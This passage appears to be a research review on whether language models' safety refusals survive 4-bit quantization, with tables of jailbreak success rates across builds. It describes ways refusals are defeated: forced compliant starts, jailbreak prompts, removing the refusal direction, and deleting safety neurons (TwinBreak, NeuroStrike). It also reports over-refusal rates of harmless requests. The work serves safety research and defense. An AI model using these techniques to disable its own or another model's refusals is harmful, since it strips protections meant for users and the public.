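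A nearly equal shift towards refusal on every prompt could explain both the 10.3-point drop in harmful compliance and the smaller increase in refusals of harmless requests, so the gap between them doesn't show that the build became better at telling the two apart. If the margins in each set of prompts follow a bell curve, the published rates imply a shift of 0.26 standard deviations on harmful jailbreaks and 0.28 on harmless ones. More of the harmful prompts would flip because more of them were near the boundary. Kaya did not plan the comparison on harmless jailbreak-style requests, so it needs repeating on new prompts.

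At 4 bits, the two Qwen models refused some harmless requests less often. Qwen2.5-3B's refusal rate on XSTest fell from 26.0 to 19.6 percent, and Qwen3-4B's on the jailbreak-style requests fell from 21.0 to 12.4 percent. The XSTest change was not significant after correction, and the Qwen3-4B comparison was again unplanned.

### Replacing the real error

The 4-bit build of a model has weights W + E, where W is the original weights and E is the rounding error. Kaya first stored W + E in 16-bit format. This reproduced both shifts: +4.8 points for Qwen2.5-3B with a forced start and −10.7 points for Llama on jailbreak prompts. The altered weights were therefore enough to cause the shifts without the software that runs 4-bit models.

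Kaya then reversed the sign of the error, giving W − E, so that every weight moves as far as it did under rounding but in the opposite direction. This tests whether Qwen2.5-3B becomes more compliant whenever its weights are disturbed. Its rate of harmful replies fell by 3.0 points, while Llama's rose by 3.7. Neither change is significant by itself, but each differs clearly from the change in the real build. Half the difference between the two builds' changes gives the part of the shift that reverses with the error, +4.6 points for Qwen2.5-3B and −7.0 for Llama. Half their sum gives the part that stays the same, +1.6 and −3.3.

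The next three builds of each model shuffled the rounding errors within each group of 64 weights. This kept the error values but moved them to different weights, to test whether the values alone produce the shift. Three more builds replaced the errors with Gaussian noise (random numbers drawn from a bell curve), scaled to the same overall size in each row of weights. The noise preserves only that overall size, so any effect it shares with rounding would have to come from size.

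Across these six random builds, Qwen2.5-3B's shifts ranged from −2.5 to +2.7 points and averaged +0.4. Llama's ranged from −7.3 to +6.5 and averaged −1.1. Neither model clearly tended to shift in one direction.

A random disturbance can be harmful even when the average shift is near zero, and one Gaussian build raised Llama's compliance by 6.5 points. The standard deviation of Llama's six shifts is about 5 points, which puts its real shift about 1.8 standard deviations below their average. Real rounding may therefore be a fairly unlucky draw from a wide range of possible disturbances rather than a special kind. The shuffled builds of Llama averaged a shift of −4.8 points, nearly half the real shift, so the error values may also have contributed.

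Finally, Kaya multiplied the real error by one half and by two. The table also includes the reversed error, which is the real error multiplied by −1. Likelihood loss, in nats per token, is Kaya's measure of general damage.

| Multiple of the real error | Qwen2.5-3B shift, points | Qwen2.5-3B likelihood loss | Llama-3.2-3B shift, points | Llama-3.2-3B likelihood loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 | −3.0 | 0.131 | +3.7 | 0.061 |
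| ½ | +2.7 | 0.033 | −5.8 | 0.005 |
| 1 | +6.2 | 0.144 | −10.3 | 0.038 |
| 2 | +10.7 | 0.855 | −17.8 | 0.224 |

Both shifts grow roughly in proportion to the error, as the margin algebra predicts for a directional push. Reversing the sign of every rounding error reverses the push, whereas an undirected disturbance would have the same effect for both signs. Random errors give pushes that average to zero over many draws. The direction of each shift therefore comes mainly from how the particular rounding error lines up with the model's weights.

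In Llama, rounding error at half its size produced more than half of the real shift but only about an eighth of the likelihood loss. A developer who checked only how well this build predicts text would probably not notice the shift.

This kind of control needs more than one random draw of noise. *Bits or permutations?* (2026) compared rounding with noise of equal power on multiple-choice questions. At 4 bits, a model with 0.6 billion weights scored 35.1 percent after rounding and 38.6 and 33.4 percent with two draws of noise, so rounding looks worse than the first draw and better than the second.

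### Different builds of the same model

Real quantization methods also produce different errors from the same weights. Kaya used several 4-bit formats to repeat the two tests that had shown a shift. These included MXFP4, which stores weights as 4-bit floating-point numbers. Kaya ran the Q4_K_M builds in llama.cpp and compared them with 16-bit versions in the same program.

| Build | Bits per weight | Qwen2.5-3B, forced start | Llama-3.2-3B, jailbreak prompts |
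|---|---|---|---|
| Plain rounding | 4.50 | +6.2 | −10.3 |
| AWQ | 4.50 | +4.8 | +1.0 |
| GPTQ | 4.50 | build failed | −5.2 |
| MXFP4 | 4.25 | −0.7 | −16.0 |
| Q4_K_M | 5.00 | −1.2 | +2.5 |

AWQ reproduced the Qwen2.5-3B shift but not the Llama one, and Q4_K_M produced neither. Q4_K_M's extra storage does not explain why it produced no shift in Qwen2.5-3B, because plain rounding with smaller groups also takes 5.00 bits per weight and still shifted that model by +4.1 points. General damage to the model does not explain the shifts either, because MXFP4 caused the largest likelihood loss of the working Qwen2.5-3B builds but no detectable shift in refusal.

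A prediction based only on the original model has to be the same for every row of a column. The outcomes for Llama range from a large fall in compliance to no detectable change, so nothing about the original model alone can fully predict them, including its baseline refusal rate and even a perfect measurement of every refusal margin.

Alignment strength could still limit the average size of the shifts, while each build's error determines their direction. Results from three small models cannot rule this out, and those from Qwen3-4B fit it well. Qwen3-4B gave the fewest harmful replies under a forced start, and none of the four artificial errors that Kaya tried on it changed its rate of harmful replies by more than 1.1 points. Its 4-bit build also had less than half as many label changes as the other two models, although rounding reduced its likelihood almost as much as Qwen2.5-3B's. To test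 this, a study would need to apply several random errors to each of many models and compare the spread of each model's shifts with its baseline.

Kaya's results also do not rule out a common tendency towards compliance in other models or formats. In the 4-bit NF4 builds that Abbas and colleagues tested, failures to refuse rose significantly in four of eight models and fell significantly in none. If each change were equally likely to go either way, four significant changes would all go in the same direction one time in eight. Three of the four models are also from the same family, SmolLM2, so this is weak evidence of a common tendency. The average increase in harmful compliance was 2.6 points after calibration against human labels, while their improved keyword detector measured a 4.7-point drop in refusals.

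### Whether the refusal direction survives

The experiments with artificial errors show that the pattern of the error matters, but they don't show what the error changes inside the model. One candidate is the refusal direction. A model's internal state at each layer is a list of numbers, and researchers find the direction by averaging the states for harmful prompts and subtracting the average for harmless ones. Arditi and colleagues (2024) found that removing this direction from a model's states largely stops it refusing, while adding it makes the model refuse harmless requests.

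Researchers measure the cosine between the directions before and after quantization, which is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Chhabra and Khalili (2025), in *Towards Understanding and Improving Refusal in Compressed Models via Mechanistic Interpretability*, found cosines of 0.99 to 0.996 for LLM.int8() and AWQ builds of Llama-2-7B and Llama-3-8B. Pruning, which removes weights, gave cosines of 0.34 to 0.90. They conclude that quantized models stay safer than pruned ones because they keep the original direction. But they publish attack success rates only for the original and pruned models, so their data cannot show whether the quantized builds kept refusing.

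Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds show that a model can refuse much less after quantization even when its refusal direction barely changes. The cosine similarity between the original and quantized directions stayed above 0.97 in every build, including those with the largest losses in refusal. Banterhearts' *Mechanistic Safety Probing Under Quantization* (2026), a technical report on the same builds, gives a cosine of 0.995 for the GPTQ build of Phi-2, whose refusal rate fell 55 points as measured by keyword matching.

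A cosine close to 1 does not prove that the direction stayed exactly the same either. Varshney (2026), in *Cosine Similarity Is Not Evidence*, points out that two estimates from different prompts will disagree slightly even within one model. If researchers split n harmful and n harmless prompts into halves and estimate the direction from each half, the expected cosine is about

1/(1 + 4/κ), where κ = nρ²/d

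Here d is the length of the list of numbers, and ρ is the distance between the harmful and harmless averages, measured in units of the typical spread of one number. For Qwen2.5-1.5B with 89 prompts of each kind, the formula gives 0.982. The direction in Varshney's simulated 4-bit build had a cosine of 0.965 with the original, while directions computed from two halves of the prompts within the 4-bit build had a cosine of 0.980 with each other. The 0.015 difference is about three times the variation between splits, so the direction probably rotated a little. At 8 bits, Varshney detected no rotation.

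Varshney also objects that Chhabra and Khalili's 0.996 cannot be interpreted because they do not report n. However, Chhabra and Khalili do describe using 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find the direction. With n = 128, Varshney's two ways of extending the formula to Llama-2-7B give about 0.967 and 0.987, both below 0.996.

Even an exact cosine would fail to detect some kinds of damage. Suppose harmful prompts average 10 along the refusal direction, harmless prompts average 2, and the model refuses above 7. If rounding lowers every value by 4, the averages become 6 and −2. The difference is still 8, so the estimated direction is unchanged, but the model no longer refuses the average harmful prompt.

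Kaya looked for such movement by measuring the position of each build's state along the original direction just before the build began or continued its reply. With a forced start, Qwen2.5-3B's 4-bit build moved 0.80 units towards compliance, and the build with the reversed error moved 0.13 units towards refusal. On the jailbreak prompts, the same 4-bit build moved further towards compliance, by 1.42 units, but its behavior did not detectably change. MXFP4 moved the forced-start state by 0.61 units without making the model more compliant.

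For Llama, position along the refusal direction correlated modestly with compliance on the jailbreak prompts across 14 builds (−0.54, p = 0.047). Yet the build with twice the real error had the largest fall in compliance, even though it moved towards compliance along the direction. For Qwen2.5-3B, the correlation across 15 builds was −0.44 and not significant. The refusal direction appears to be related to the shifts, but it does not reliably predict them.

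Developers might be able to gauge alignment strength before quantization by measuring the length of the refusal direction. Banterhearts reports an average length of 19.0 for the AWQ and GPTQ builds that lost refusals while keeping their text quality, compared with 54.9 for the others (p = 0.036). The published lengths show that the others are four Qwen builds, so the comparison may reflect a difference between model families. The reported p-value also matches a one-sided test, and a two-sided test gives 0.073.

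Across the six original models, the rank correlation between this length and the share of refusals kept under GPTQ is −0.09, calculated from the published figures. Phi-2 has the longest direction but kept only 5 percent of its refusals. Excluding Phi-2 raises the correlation to +0.60, which is still not statistically significant with five models.

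## Experiments that change the safety training and keep the model

Kaya's experiments altered the rounding error and kept the original weights. Testing claim (c), that stronger safety training makes refusals survive quantization better, instead requires giving one model different amounts of safety training and quantizing every version in the same way.

"Stronger" safety training can mean that a model refuses more requests, or that its refusals are more likely to persist when the weights change. In the margin model, refusals are more likely to persist if training widens their margins or lowers σ by making the margins less sensitive to each weight. As with Model A, a refusal rate can be high without wide margins.

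*When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026) reports an extreme example from fine-tuning, without quantization. A version of Llama 3.1 with preference training for safety gave no harmful answers on HEx-PHI, a set of harmful requests. Its attack success rate rose to 67.0 percent after further training on 100 harmless examples from Alpaca, a general instruction dataset, and was 67.9 percent with 5,000 examples. As with Llama-2 in Chen and colleagues' audit, an excellent initial score did not protect the model.

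### More safety training, then 4-bit weights

Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Aligned but Fragile*, did test quantization. They took two finished chat models, Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Qwen2-7B-Instruct, and gave each 100 further steps of supervised safety training on 800 examples. They then stored the weights of the original and the retrained versions in 4 bits, leaving the intermediate results at 16. All versions answered harmful requests from HarmBench, and the researchers scored the replies with HarmBench's own classifier, with the safety model Llama Guard 3, and by checking for refusal phrases at the start. These are the attack success rates in percent:

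| Version | Classifier, 16-bit | Classifier, 4-bit | Llama Guard, 16-bit | Llama Guard, 4-bit | Phrases, 16-bit | Phrases, 4-bit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B, original | 10.7 | 21.0 | 8.3 | 18.3 | 13.3 | 22.8 |
| Llama-3-8B, 100 more steps | 6.7 | 9.0 | 5.7 | 8.3 | 7.3 | 13.7 |
| Qwen2-7B, original | 29.7 | 27.7 | 30.7 | 28.3 | 33.3 | 33.3 |
| Qwen2-7B, 100 more steps | 11.0 | 8.7 | 9.3 | 8.3 | 10.3 | 11.7 |

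The Llama results support claim (c). According to the classifier, quantization raised the attack success rate by 10.3 percentage points for the original model but only 2.3 points for the retrained version. The published rates are consistent with a test of 300 prompts. With that many prompts, the 8-point difference between the two increases is about 2.2 times its standard error, even if the four sets of replies are treated as independent.

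The Qwen results can't confirm this, since 4-bit weights did not clearly harm either version. But they do count against claim (b), because the original Qwen complied with nearly three times as many harmful requests as the original Llama, yet Llama was the one that got worse.

Liu and colleagues also added random Gaussian noise to the weights, which disturbed Qwen much more than 4-bit rounding did. With this noise, Llama Guard's rate rose less in the retrained Llama than in the original, but more in the retrained Qwen. At the highest noise level they tried on both models, the rate rose by 14.0 points for the original Llama and by 5.0 for the retrained version. For Qwen, it rose by 8.3 points in the original, from 30.7 to 39.0 percent, and by 15.9 in the retrained version, from 9.3 to 25.2 percent. The original Qwen kept 88 percent of its resistance to harmful requests, and the retrained one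 kept 82 percent. The retrained Qwen also worsened more on the classifier and the phrase check.

The margin model could plausibly explain this. The extra training turned about 20% of Qwen's replies from harmful to harmless, and many of those requests may have ended up only just past the boundary. Llama had far fewer harmful replies to correct, so more of its training may have widened margins that were already positive. Nobody measured the margins, so this is a guess. Still, by Llama Guard's count, the retrained Qwen was safer than the original at every noise level, even though it lost more safety. A developer who wants the safest quantized model might therefore benefit from adding safety training, but can't assume that it will reduce the loss.

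Rounding the intermediate results to 4 bits as well was much more damaging. The attack success rate measured by Llama Guard rose from 8.3 to 37.0 percent for the original Llama and from 5.7 to 25.0 percent for the retrained one, so the extra training again limited the increase. Qwen broke down, with a perplexity above 3,000. HarmBench's classifier found no harmful replies from the original Qwen after this rounding, while the phrase check gave it an attack success rate of 100 percent, presumably because its replies were gibberish.

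### Training against small changes in the weights

Liu and colleagues then tried to improve robustness directly. Ordinary training lowers the loss, a measure of error on the training examples, at the model's exact weights, without taking nearby weights into account. Two versions of a model could both have a loss of 0.10, but small random changes to the weights could raise the average loss to 0.15 in one and 0.50 in the other. The paper calls this increase the robustness gap, which is 0.05 for the first version and 0.40 for the second.

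To shrink the gap, they used zeroth-order optimization, which estimates the direction of each training step by trial. It adds a small random change βv to the weights θ, subtracts the same change, and compares the two losses:

estimated gradient = [f(θ + βv) − f(θ − βv)] ÷ 2β × v

The method evaluates the model only at disturbed weights, so it lowers the average loss around the current weights. Liu and colleagues prove that once ordinary training has converged, one sufficiently small step reduces the expected gap.

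They applied ten such steps to the retrained Llama, first to all its layers and then to only four layers, chosen in three ways. One choice used the layers whose disturbance did most harm to safety. The other two used SNIP and WANDA, scores designed for deciding which weights a model can do without. These are the attack success rates by HarmBench's classifier, in percent:

| Version of Llama-3-8B | 16-bit | 4-bit weights | Random weight noise |
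|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10.7 | 21.0 | 16.7 |
| 100 steps of safety training | 6.7 | 9.0 | 12.0 |
| Then ten steps on all layers | 6.7 | 6.7 | 12.0 |
| Then ten steps on the most sensitive layers | 7.0 | 9.0 | 10.7 |
| Then ten steps on layers chosen by SNIP | 7.0 | 11.3 | 10.7 |
| Then ten steps on layers chosen by WANDA | 7.0 | 13.7 | 10.7 |

Refining all the layers left the refusal rate at 16 bits unchanged and eliminated the loss at 4 bits. At face value, this result separates the two meanings of stronger alignment, because the model kept more of its refusals after quantization without refusing more often beforehand.

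The noise column casts doubt on that reading. Refinement on all layers tests the model under random changes to its weights, so it ought to help against random noise, but it made no difference at this level. At a milder level, the three measures changed by at most 0.1 points. The ten steps also changed the model's perplexity by only 0.0002, which suggests that they barely moved the weights. Even a tiny change can make some weights round to a different stored value, which changes the rounding error. The three selective refinements also fit this explanation, since their rates were equal at 16 bits and under noise but ranged from 9.0 to 13.7 percent at 4 bits. Kaya's random errors changed a smaller Llama's compliance by about this much, so chance differences in rounding could explain most of the variation between the refined versions.

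This strengthens the case that the first 100 steps helped Llama. The five retrained versions give a rough idea of how much results vary between near-identical models, and they lost between 0 and 6.7 points at 4 bits. The original lost more, at 10.3 points. Its loss is also the largest by the other two measures, though only narrowly by the phrase check, at 9.5 points against 8.3.

However, the 100 steps of training also raised Llama's perplexity from 8.28 to 9.41. The study did not compare this model with one given 100 steps of unrelated training, and it did not measure over-refusal.

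### Spreading refusal across more neurons

In *Addition by Subtraction*, Dashtbani and Dmitrienko (2026) study attacks that delete the few neurons on which refusal most depends. They do not test quantization. Their defense, ABS-Align, finds these neurons by comparing a model's activity on pairs of nearly identical harmful and harmless prompts. It then switches the neurons off in stages, most important first, while preference training teaches the rest of the model to refuse. At the end, it switches them back on.

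The paper compares ABS-Align with two other training methods on Llama-3-8B-Instruct. Circuit Breaker trains the model to divert internal states that lead to harmful answers, and Deep Refusal trains it to refuse while its refusal direction is sometimes removed. TwinBreak and NeuroStrike are attacks that find and delete safety neurons in different ways. Attack scores run from 0 for no harmful help to 1:

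| Version | Jailbreak prompts fulfilled | TwinBreak | NeuroStrike | Refusal direction removed | Harmless prompts refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 48.3% | 0.81 | 0.84 | 0.75 | 5% |
| Circuit Breaker | 16.1% | 0.16 | 0.79 | 0.24 | 4% |
| Deep Refusal | 21.8% | 0.25 | 0.06 | 0.07 | 48% |
| ABS-Align | 17.8% | 0.11 | 0.03 | 0.05 | 1% |

Models trained with Circuit Breaker and ABS-Align resist jailbreak prompts about equally well, but they respond differently to NeuroStrike, an attack that deletes neurons. NeuroStrike works almost as well on the Circuit Breaker model as on the original model and has almost no effect on the ABS-Align model. Refusal rates on jailbreak prompts would not have predicted this difference. The Circuit Breaker model also holds up well against TwinBreak, another attack that deletes neurons, so a model can withstand one change to its weights and fail under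 another of the same general kind.

A smaller experiment on Gemma-2-2B-IT separated the effect of extra safety training from the rest of the method. TwinBreak scored 0.71 against the original model, 0.52 after the same preference training with no neurons switched off, 0.50 with random neurons switched off during training, and 0.23 after the full method. Extra safety training therefore helped a little, and switching off the model's usual refusal neurons during training helped much more.

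It is unclear whether this would carry over to quantization. The attacks delete up to a few percent of the neurons, chosen because they matter for refusal, while rounding changes nearly every weight slightly. Running the ABS-Align models in an ordinary 4-bit format would be an easy way to find out.

### Changing the quantization objective

Two further methods leave the full-precision model alone and build a concern for safety into quantization itself. Wee, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Safety-Preserving PTQ via Contrastive Alignment Loss*, adjust how a model's weights and inputs are rescaled and rotated before rounding. As in AWQ, these adjustments cancel out at full precision, so they affect only the rounding error. The usual objective is to keep the build's output close to the original's. Wee and colleagues add a second term that pushes the build away from the pretrained model, the version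 that existed before instruction and safety training:

loss = KL(chat model ‖ build) − α × KL(pretrained model ‖ build)

KL divergence measures how far apart two sets of token probabilities are and is zero when they match. The first term covers the 500 tokens to which the chat model assigns the highest probability, and the second covers the 500 on which the chat and pretrained models differ most. The main experiments used an α of 0.75 and ordinary Wikipedia text, with no safety examples.

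The second term of this loss rewards distance from the pretrained model even when the build already matches the chat model. The paper is therefore wrong to argue that matching the chat model gives the lowest loss when α is 1 and every token is included. Suppose there are only two tokens, and "Sure" has a probability of 0.1 in the chat model and 0.6 in the pretrained one. With α at 0.75, a build that copies the chat model has a loss of −0.56, but one that lowers the probability of "Sure" to 0.01 has a lower loss of −1.43. The method can therefore push a build beyond the chat model's behavior instead of preserving it. This may also be why versions of the loss that didn't select 500 differing tokens became unstable at α = 1, where perplexity exceeded 69,000.

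Wee and colleagues rounded both weights and intermediate results to 4 bits. Their main test was SafetyBench, a set of multiple-choice questions about safety. These are the percentages of correct answers:

| Version | Llama-3.1-8B | Llama-2-7B | Qwen2-7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16-bit chat model | 62.6 | 50.0 | 69.4 |
| GPTQ | 36.6 | 35.7 | 36.9 |
| OSTQuant | 57.5 | 48.9 | 66.5 |
| With the contrastive loss | 60.1 | 49.7 | 66.8 |

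GPTQ is a poor comparison because it severely degraded all three models at this setting. OSTQuant is the fair comparison because the new method uses the same adjustments and changes only the loss. The new method scores 2.6 points higher than OSTQuant on Llama-3.1 and 0.3 points higher on Qwen2. Even the 2.6-point gain may be overstated, because the chosen α scored best on this same benchmark, and values of 0.5 and 1 gave 58.1 and 59.0. SafetyBench tests whether a model recognizes the safe answer, not whether it refuses. Wee and colleagues report that their method also did best on AdvBench attacks against Qwen2-7B.

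In *Q-realign*, Tan, Song and colleagues (2026) measure harmful replies directly, but in models that fine-tuning had already made less safe. They fit a linear boundary in each layer of the original aligned model, separating its internal states on harmful prompts from those on harmless ones. Their quantization objective keeps the fine-tuned model's output on harmless prompts unchanged and pushes its internal states on harmful prompts towards the harmful side of the boundary, where the aligned model would refuse.

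Fine-tuning on Alpaca data with 10 percent malicious examples had raised the rate of harmful replies to 44.2 percent in Llama-2-7B-Chat, 67.1 percent in Gemma2-9B and 60.4 percent in Qwen2.5-7B. After Q-realign, with weights and intermediate results in 8 bits, the rates were 8.7, 4.0 and 5.8 percent. With 4-bit weights and 16-bit intermediate results, Llama's rate was 13.6 percent. The paper is inconsistent about whether the fine-tuned models in this comparison were themselves quantized, so the drop may not show how much Q-realign improves on ordinary quantization. A cleaner comparison changes only the prompts used during quantization. Llama's rate was 8.7 percent when 75 percent of those prompts were harmful and 15.8 percent when 50 percent were.

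Like Kaya's comparison of formats, these results show that the baseline refusal rate alone cannot determine whether a model keeps refusing after quantization. But Tan and colleagues supply harmful prompts, Wee and colleagues supply a pretrained model that the quantized model should avoid resembling, and Chen and colleagues' Q-resafe repairs a quantized model with extra safety data. Standard quantization programs use no such information, so these methods do not show how much the baseline matters when a developer uses an ordinary format.

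### The comparison still missing

None of these five papers varies only the amount of safety training before quantization. Liu and colleagues come closest, and their Llama result supports claim (c). Together with the pruning experiments, it also supports the idea that training can make refusals withstand changes to the weights, which is the second meaning of stronger alignment. The experiments do not show that a higher refusal rate causes this robustness, and retraining Qwen raised its refusal rate but made it less robust to noise.

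A direct test would take one model without safety training and train copies for, say, 50, 100, 200 and 400 steps on the same safety data. Other copies would train for the same numbers of steps on harmless data, to show the effect of training alone. Researchers would measure every copy's refusal margins and then quantize it at several levels of rounding error. If wider margins predicted fewer lost refusals and higher refusal rates did not, developers would know to measure the margins.

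## Family, training method, size and software as rival explanations

Without an experiment of that kind, the evidence for claim (b) comes from comparing finished models, which differ in many ways besides how often they refuse. Any of these other differences could create a link between baseline refusal and robustness by increasing both, or hide a real link by making a model refuse more but also making it less robust.

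### Size

Larger models might refuse more reliably and also tolerate rounding better because they have spare weights. *MOMAT* (2026), a paper on defending quantized models against jailbreaks, explains its results this way. Quantization raised the attack success rate of a model with 7 billion weights by 4.4 points on AdvBench and 3.0 points on another prompt set, Malicious Instruct. For a model with 13 billion weights, the rates fell by 0.7 and 2.0 points. This comparison can't show that spare capacity was the reason, since any other difference between the two models could have had the same effect.

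Extra weights reduce the disturbance from rounding only if each weight's effect on the margin shrinks faster than the square root of the number of weights grows. For a given rounding step, the variance of the disturbance is proportional to the number of weights times the average squared effect of one weight on the margin. If one model has four times as many weights as another and each has half as much effect, the two changes cancel and the standard deviation, σ, stays the same. If each has a quarter as much effect, σ halves.

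In the study of compressed caches, Qwen-2.5-72B lost 1.4 percent of its refusals with a 4-bit cache and the 7B model lost 85.5 percent, while Yi-1.5-34B lost 9.9 percent and the 9B model lost 11.3 percent. In both pairs, the larger model also had the higher baseline refusal rate. These results fit the hypothesis, but the difference in size could also explain them.

To separate the two, researchers need a pair in which the smaller model refuses more. The Llama 3.2 models in Kadadekar's study are such a pair, at least by keyword detector. These are the shares of their original refusals that the models in the study's two same-family pairs retained, calculated from the keyword counts:

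| Model | Baseline refusal rate | GPTQ | AWQ | Q2_K |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 93.6% | 27% | 34% | 39% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 76.4% | 73% | 70% | 121% |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 84.1% | 43% | 71% | 41% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93.2% | 80% | 85% | 87% |

The larger model did better in all six comparisons, including the three where it had the lower baseline. The 121 percent figure probably reflects a change in wording, but the larger Llama also lost less under GPTQ by the judge's count, even though the two baselines were tied on that measure.

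Across all the models, size also does better than the baseline rate at predicting keyword losses. These rank correlations come from the published rates, using six models for GPTQ and five for AWQ:

| Predictor | GPTQ, points lost | GPTQ, retained share | AWQ, points lost | AWQ, retained share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline refusal rate | +0.49 | +0.09 | +0.40 | +0.40 |
| Number of weights | −0.89 | +0.77 | −1.00 | +0.30 |

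The two correlations between size and points lost are significant at the 5 percent level, but they overstate the importance of size because Mistral-7B, one of the largest models, had few points to lose. Neither correlation between size and retained share is significant.

The judge's labels are a bigger problem for the size explanation. As noted earlier, the largest judge-scored change under GPTQ, 51.4 points, must belong to one of the two 7B models. The largest change under AWQ, which Kadadekar gives as 56.8 points, must also belong to a 7B model, because no smaller model changed by more than 37.4 points. Mistral is the likelier candidate, because the keyword detector misses most of its refusals and would also miss a drop in them. If the GPTQ figure belongs to Qwen2.5-7B instead, that model kept about half of its refusals, a smaller share than the 68 percent Qwen2.5-1.5B kept.

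Other evidence on size is mixed. In *Quantization Breaks the Format*, Park, Kim and Lee (2026) prefilled the replies of GGUF builds with compliant openings. According to Kaya, they found that failures at 2 bits were concentrated in the smallest models. In Banterhearts' *Technical Report 139* (2026), however, Llama-3.1-8B was less robust than Llama-3.2-3B in long adversarial conversations with GGUF builds. Those two models come from different releases, so they differ in more than size. For social bias, Hua and colleagues found no steady trend with size among the Qwen 2.5 models.

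Size therefore plausibly explains why very small models lose more refusals under severe rounding, but it is much less certain that a model with 8 billion weights is safer to quantize than one with 3 billion.

### Family

Models from one developer usually share training data, architecture and much of their safety training. Kadadekar's study tests two Llamas, two Qwens, one Phi and one Mistral. If models in the same family also respond to quantization in similar ways, these six models amount to fewer than six independent cases. They would amount to four if models in the same family were equally robust, and to about 4.7 if half of the variation in robustness were common to a family.

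With four independent models, there is a one in twelve chance that ranking them by refusal rate would perfectly match or perfectly reverse their ranking by how well they keep refusing after quantization, even if the two were unrelated. No ranking of four models could therefore be significant at the 5 percent level.

Family can also hide a real link. Take four invented models:

| Model | Baseline refusal rate | Retained share |
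|---|---|---|
| Family X, first model | 90% | 60% |
| Family X, second model | 80% | 50% |
| Family Y, first model | 70% | 90% |
| Family Y, second model | 60% | 80% |

Within each family, the model that refuses more also retains more of its refusals after quantization. Across all four models, the rank correlation between refusal rate and retention is −0.6, because family Y refuses less but is less affected by rounding. This kind of reversal is called Simpson's paradox. Kadadekar raises it in a study that paired several measures of text quality with several measures of safety. All 36 pairs correlated positively in some models and negatively in others, so one pooled figure would have misrepresented many of the models.

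In the GPTQ results, however, family explains little. The retained shares of the two Llamas differ by 46 percentage points and those of the two Qwens by 37, while the averages for Llama, Qwen and Mistral are much closer together, at 50, 62 and 48 percent. Phi-2 retains far less, at 5 percent, but it is the only Phi model, so its fragility could be particular to that model or shared by the family.

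General damage from rounding seems to depend more on family. Kaya's three models are close in size, but plain 4-bit rounding damaged the two Qwen models almost equally, and nearly four times as much as Llama. Llama still had the largest change on jailbreak prompts, so refusals can change even in a family that generally tolerates rounding well.

Model families also differ in how long their developers pretrained them. Longer pretraining may pack more information into each weight, so that the same rounding error destroys more of it. Developers who pretrain for longer may also train refusal more thoroughly. Their models would then refuse more at full precision and still lose more under quantization, which would hide any benefit of safety training. To test this, researchers could save copies of one model at several points during pretraining, give each copy the same safety training and quantize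 them all. Comparing finished models can't isolate the effect of pretraining length, because models with longer pretraining tend to be newer and differ in many other ways.

### Training method

A training method could affect the baseline refusal rate and the refusal margins separately. One method might stop once the model prefers to refuse, while another keeps widening the margin. Two models could then refuse equally often but have very different margins. The short version of the cache study attributes its models' different weaknesses to training after pretraining rather than to architecture.

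In *Alignment Robustness Under Quantization*, Banterhearts classifies Kadadekar's six models by training method: PPO (proximal policy optimization, a form of reinforcement learning) for both Llamas and Mistral, DPO (direct preference optimization) for both Qwens, and supervised training with reinforcement learning from human feedback for Phi-2. Training method had no statistically significant effect on how steeply safety fell as bits were removed (F = 0.62, p = 0.477).

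This null result is very weak evidence, partly because of the training-method labels. Banterhearts cites no paper or model card from the models' developers to support them. The first and third categories also overlap, because PPO is one way of doing reinforcement learning from human feedback. A single label also can't describe a developer that combines several methods.

Even with correct labels, the test could not separate the effect of training method from that of model family, because both DPO models are Qwens and the only model in the third group is Phi-2. If the Qwens had been more robust, either DPO or something else about Qwen could have been responsible.

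The published statistics don't match the description either. F compares variation between groups with variation within them. With three or more groups, an F of 0.62 can't give a p-value below about 0.53, however many models there are. The reported p-value is 0.477, which fits a comparison of two groups with six values in total. Elsewhere, Banterhearts describes the same result as a comparison of four model families. The test can't have compared all three methods or all four families, and it is unclear which groups it did compare. The data also came only from GGUF builds, before the AWQ and GPTQ runs that produced the largest losses.

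Banterhearts nevertheless suggests that DPO may protect refusals from AWQ, perhaps by spreading them over more weights. This rests on Qwen2.5-1.5B keeping 71 percent of its refusals under AWQ while Llama-3.2-1B kept 34 percent. But Llama-3.2-3B, which has the PPO label, kept 70 percent under AWQ, and under GPTQ it kept 73 percent while Qwen2.5-1.5B kept 43 percent. The gap between the first two models could just as well reflect Llama-3.2-1B's fragility.

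A proper test would be to train copies of one base model by different methods until they refused equally often, and then quantize them all. Dashtbani and Dmitrienko nearly did the first step with a single Llama model, but then deleted neurons instead of quantizing the weights.

### Chat templates and the program that runs the model

Before a chat model receives a user's message, the software inserts it into a chat template, which adds markers for the start and end of each turn and sometimes a standing instruction. The developer uses a particular template during safety training, so a model given a different one may answer requests it was trained to refuse. A GGUF file contains its own copy of the template. Programs built around Hugging Face's libraries read it from a separate file, and the two copies can differ.

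Because Kadadekar's AWQ and GPTQ builds ran in Transformers, a Hugging Face library, and their baselines in Ollama, the measured loss for a GPTQ build is the sum of two changes:

total loss = (16-bit in Ollama − 16-bit in Transformers) + (16-bit in Transformers − GPTQ in Transformers)

where each term is a refusal rate. Only the second bracket is the effect of quantization. Llama-3.2-3B fell from 76.4 percent to 55.5, a loss of 20.9 points. If the 16-bit model had refused 60 percent of the prompts in Transformers (an invented figure), the change of software would account for 16.4 of those points and quantization for 4.5.

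The researchers loaded the 16-bit models in Transformers to study their internal states, but the published results include no refusal rates for the models in that setup, which would have supplied the missing figure. Banterhearts states that the AWQ and GPTQ builds received the same prompt templates as the GGUF builds. This may mean only that the requests were worded the same way, because other work from the program found differences between the chat templates.

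Banterhearts' *Conclusive Report 134-137* (2026) compares three of the same models, the two small Llamas and Qwen2.5-1.5B, as 4-bit and 8-bit builds in Ollama and as 16-bit models in vLLM and TGI, a similar serving program. Moving from Ollama to vLLM lowered a combined safety score by 6 to 25 points, depending on the model. Because the 16-bit copies scored lower, quantization can't have caused the drop. vLLM and TGI, which both use the Hugging Face templates, gave the same result on 95.7 percent of items. Banterhearts attributes the gap between Ollama and vLLM to the templates.

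A shift of that size could explain much of the loss in some AWQ and GPTQ builds. The comparison is indirect, because the score also covers bias and truthfulness and the experiment did not include Transformers. In a separate test with 39,060 samples, however, sending Ollama up to eight requests at once changed safety by at most 0.4 points, because Ollama queued them.

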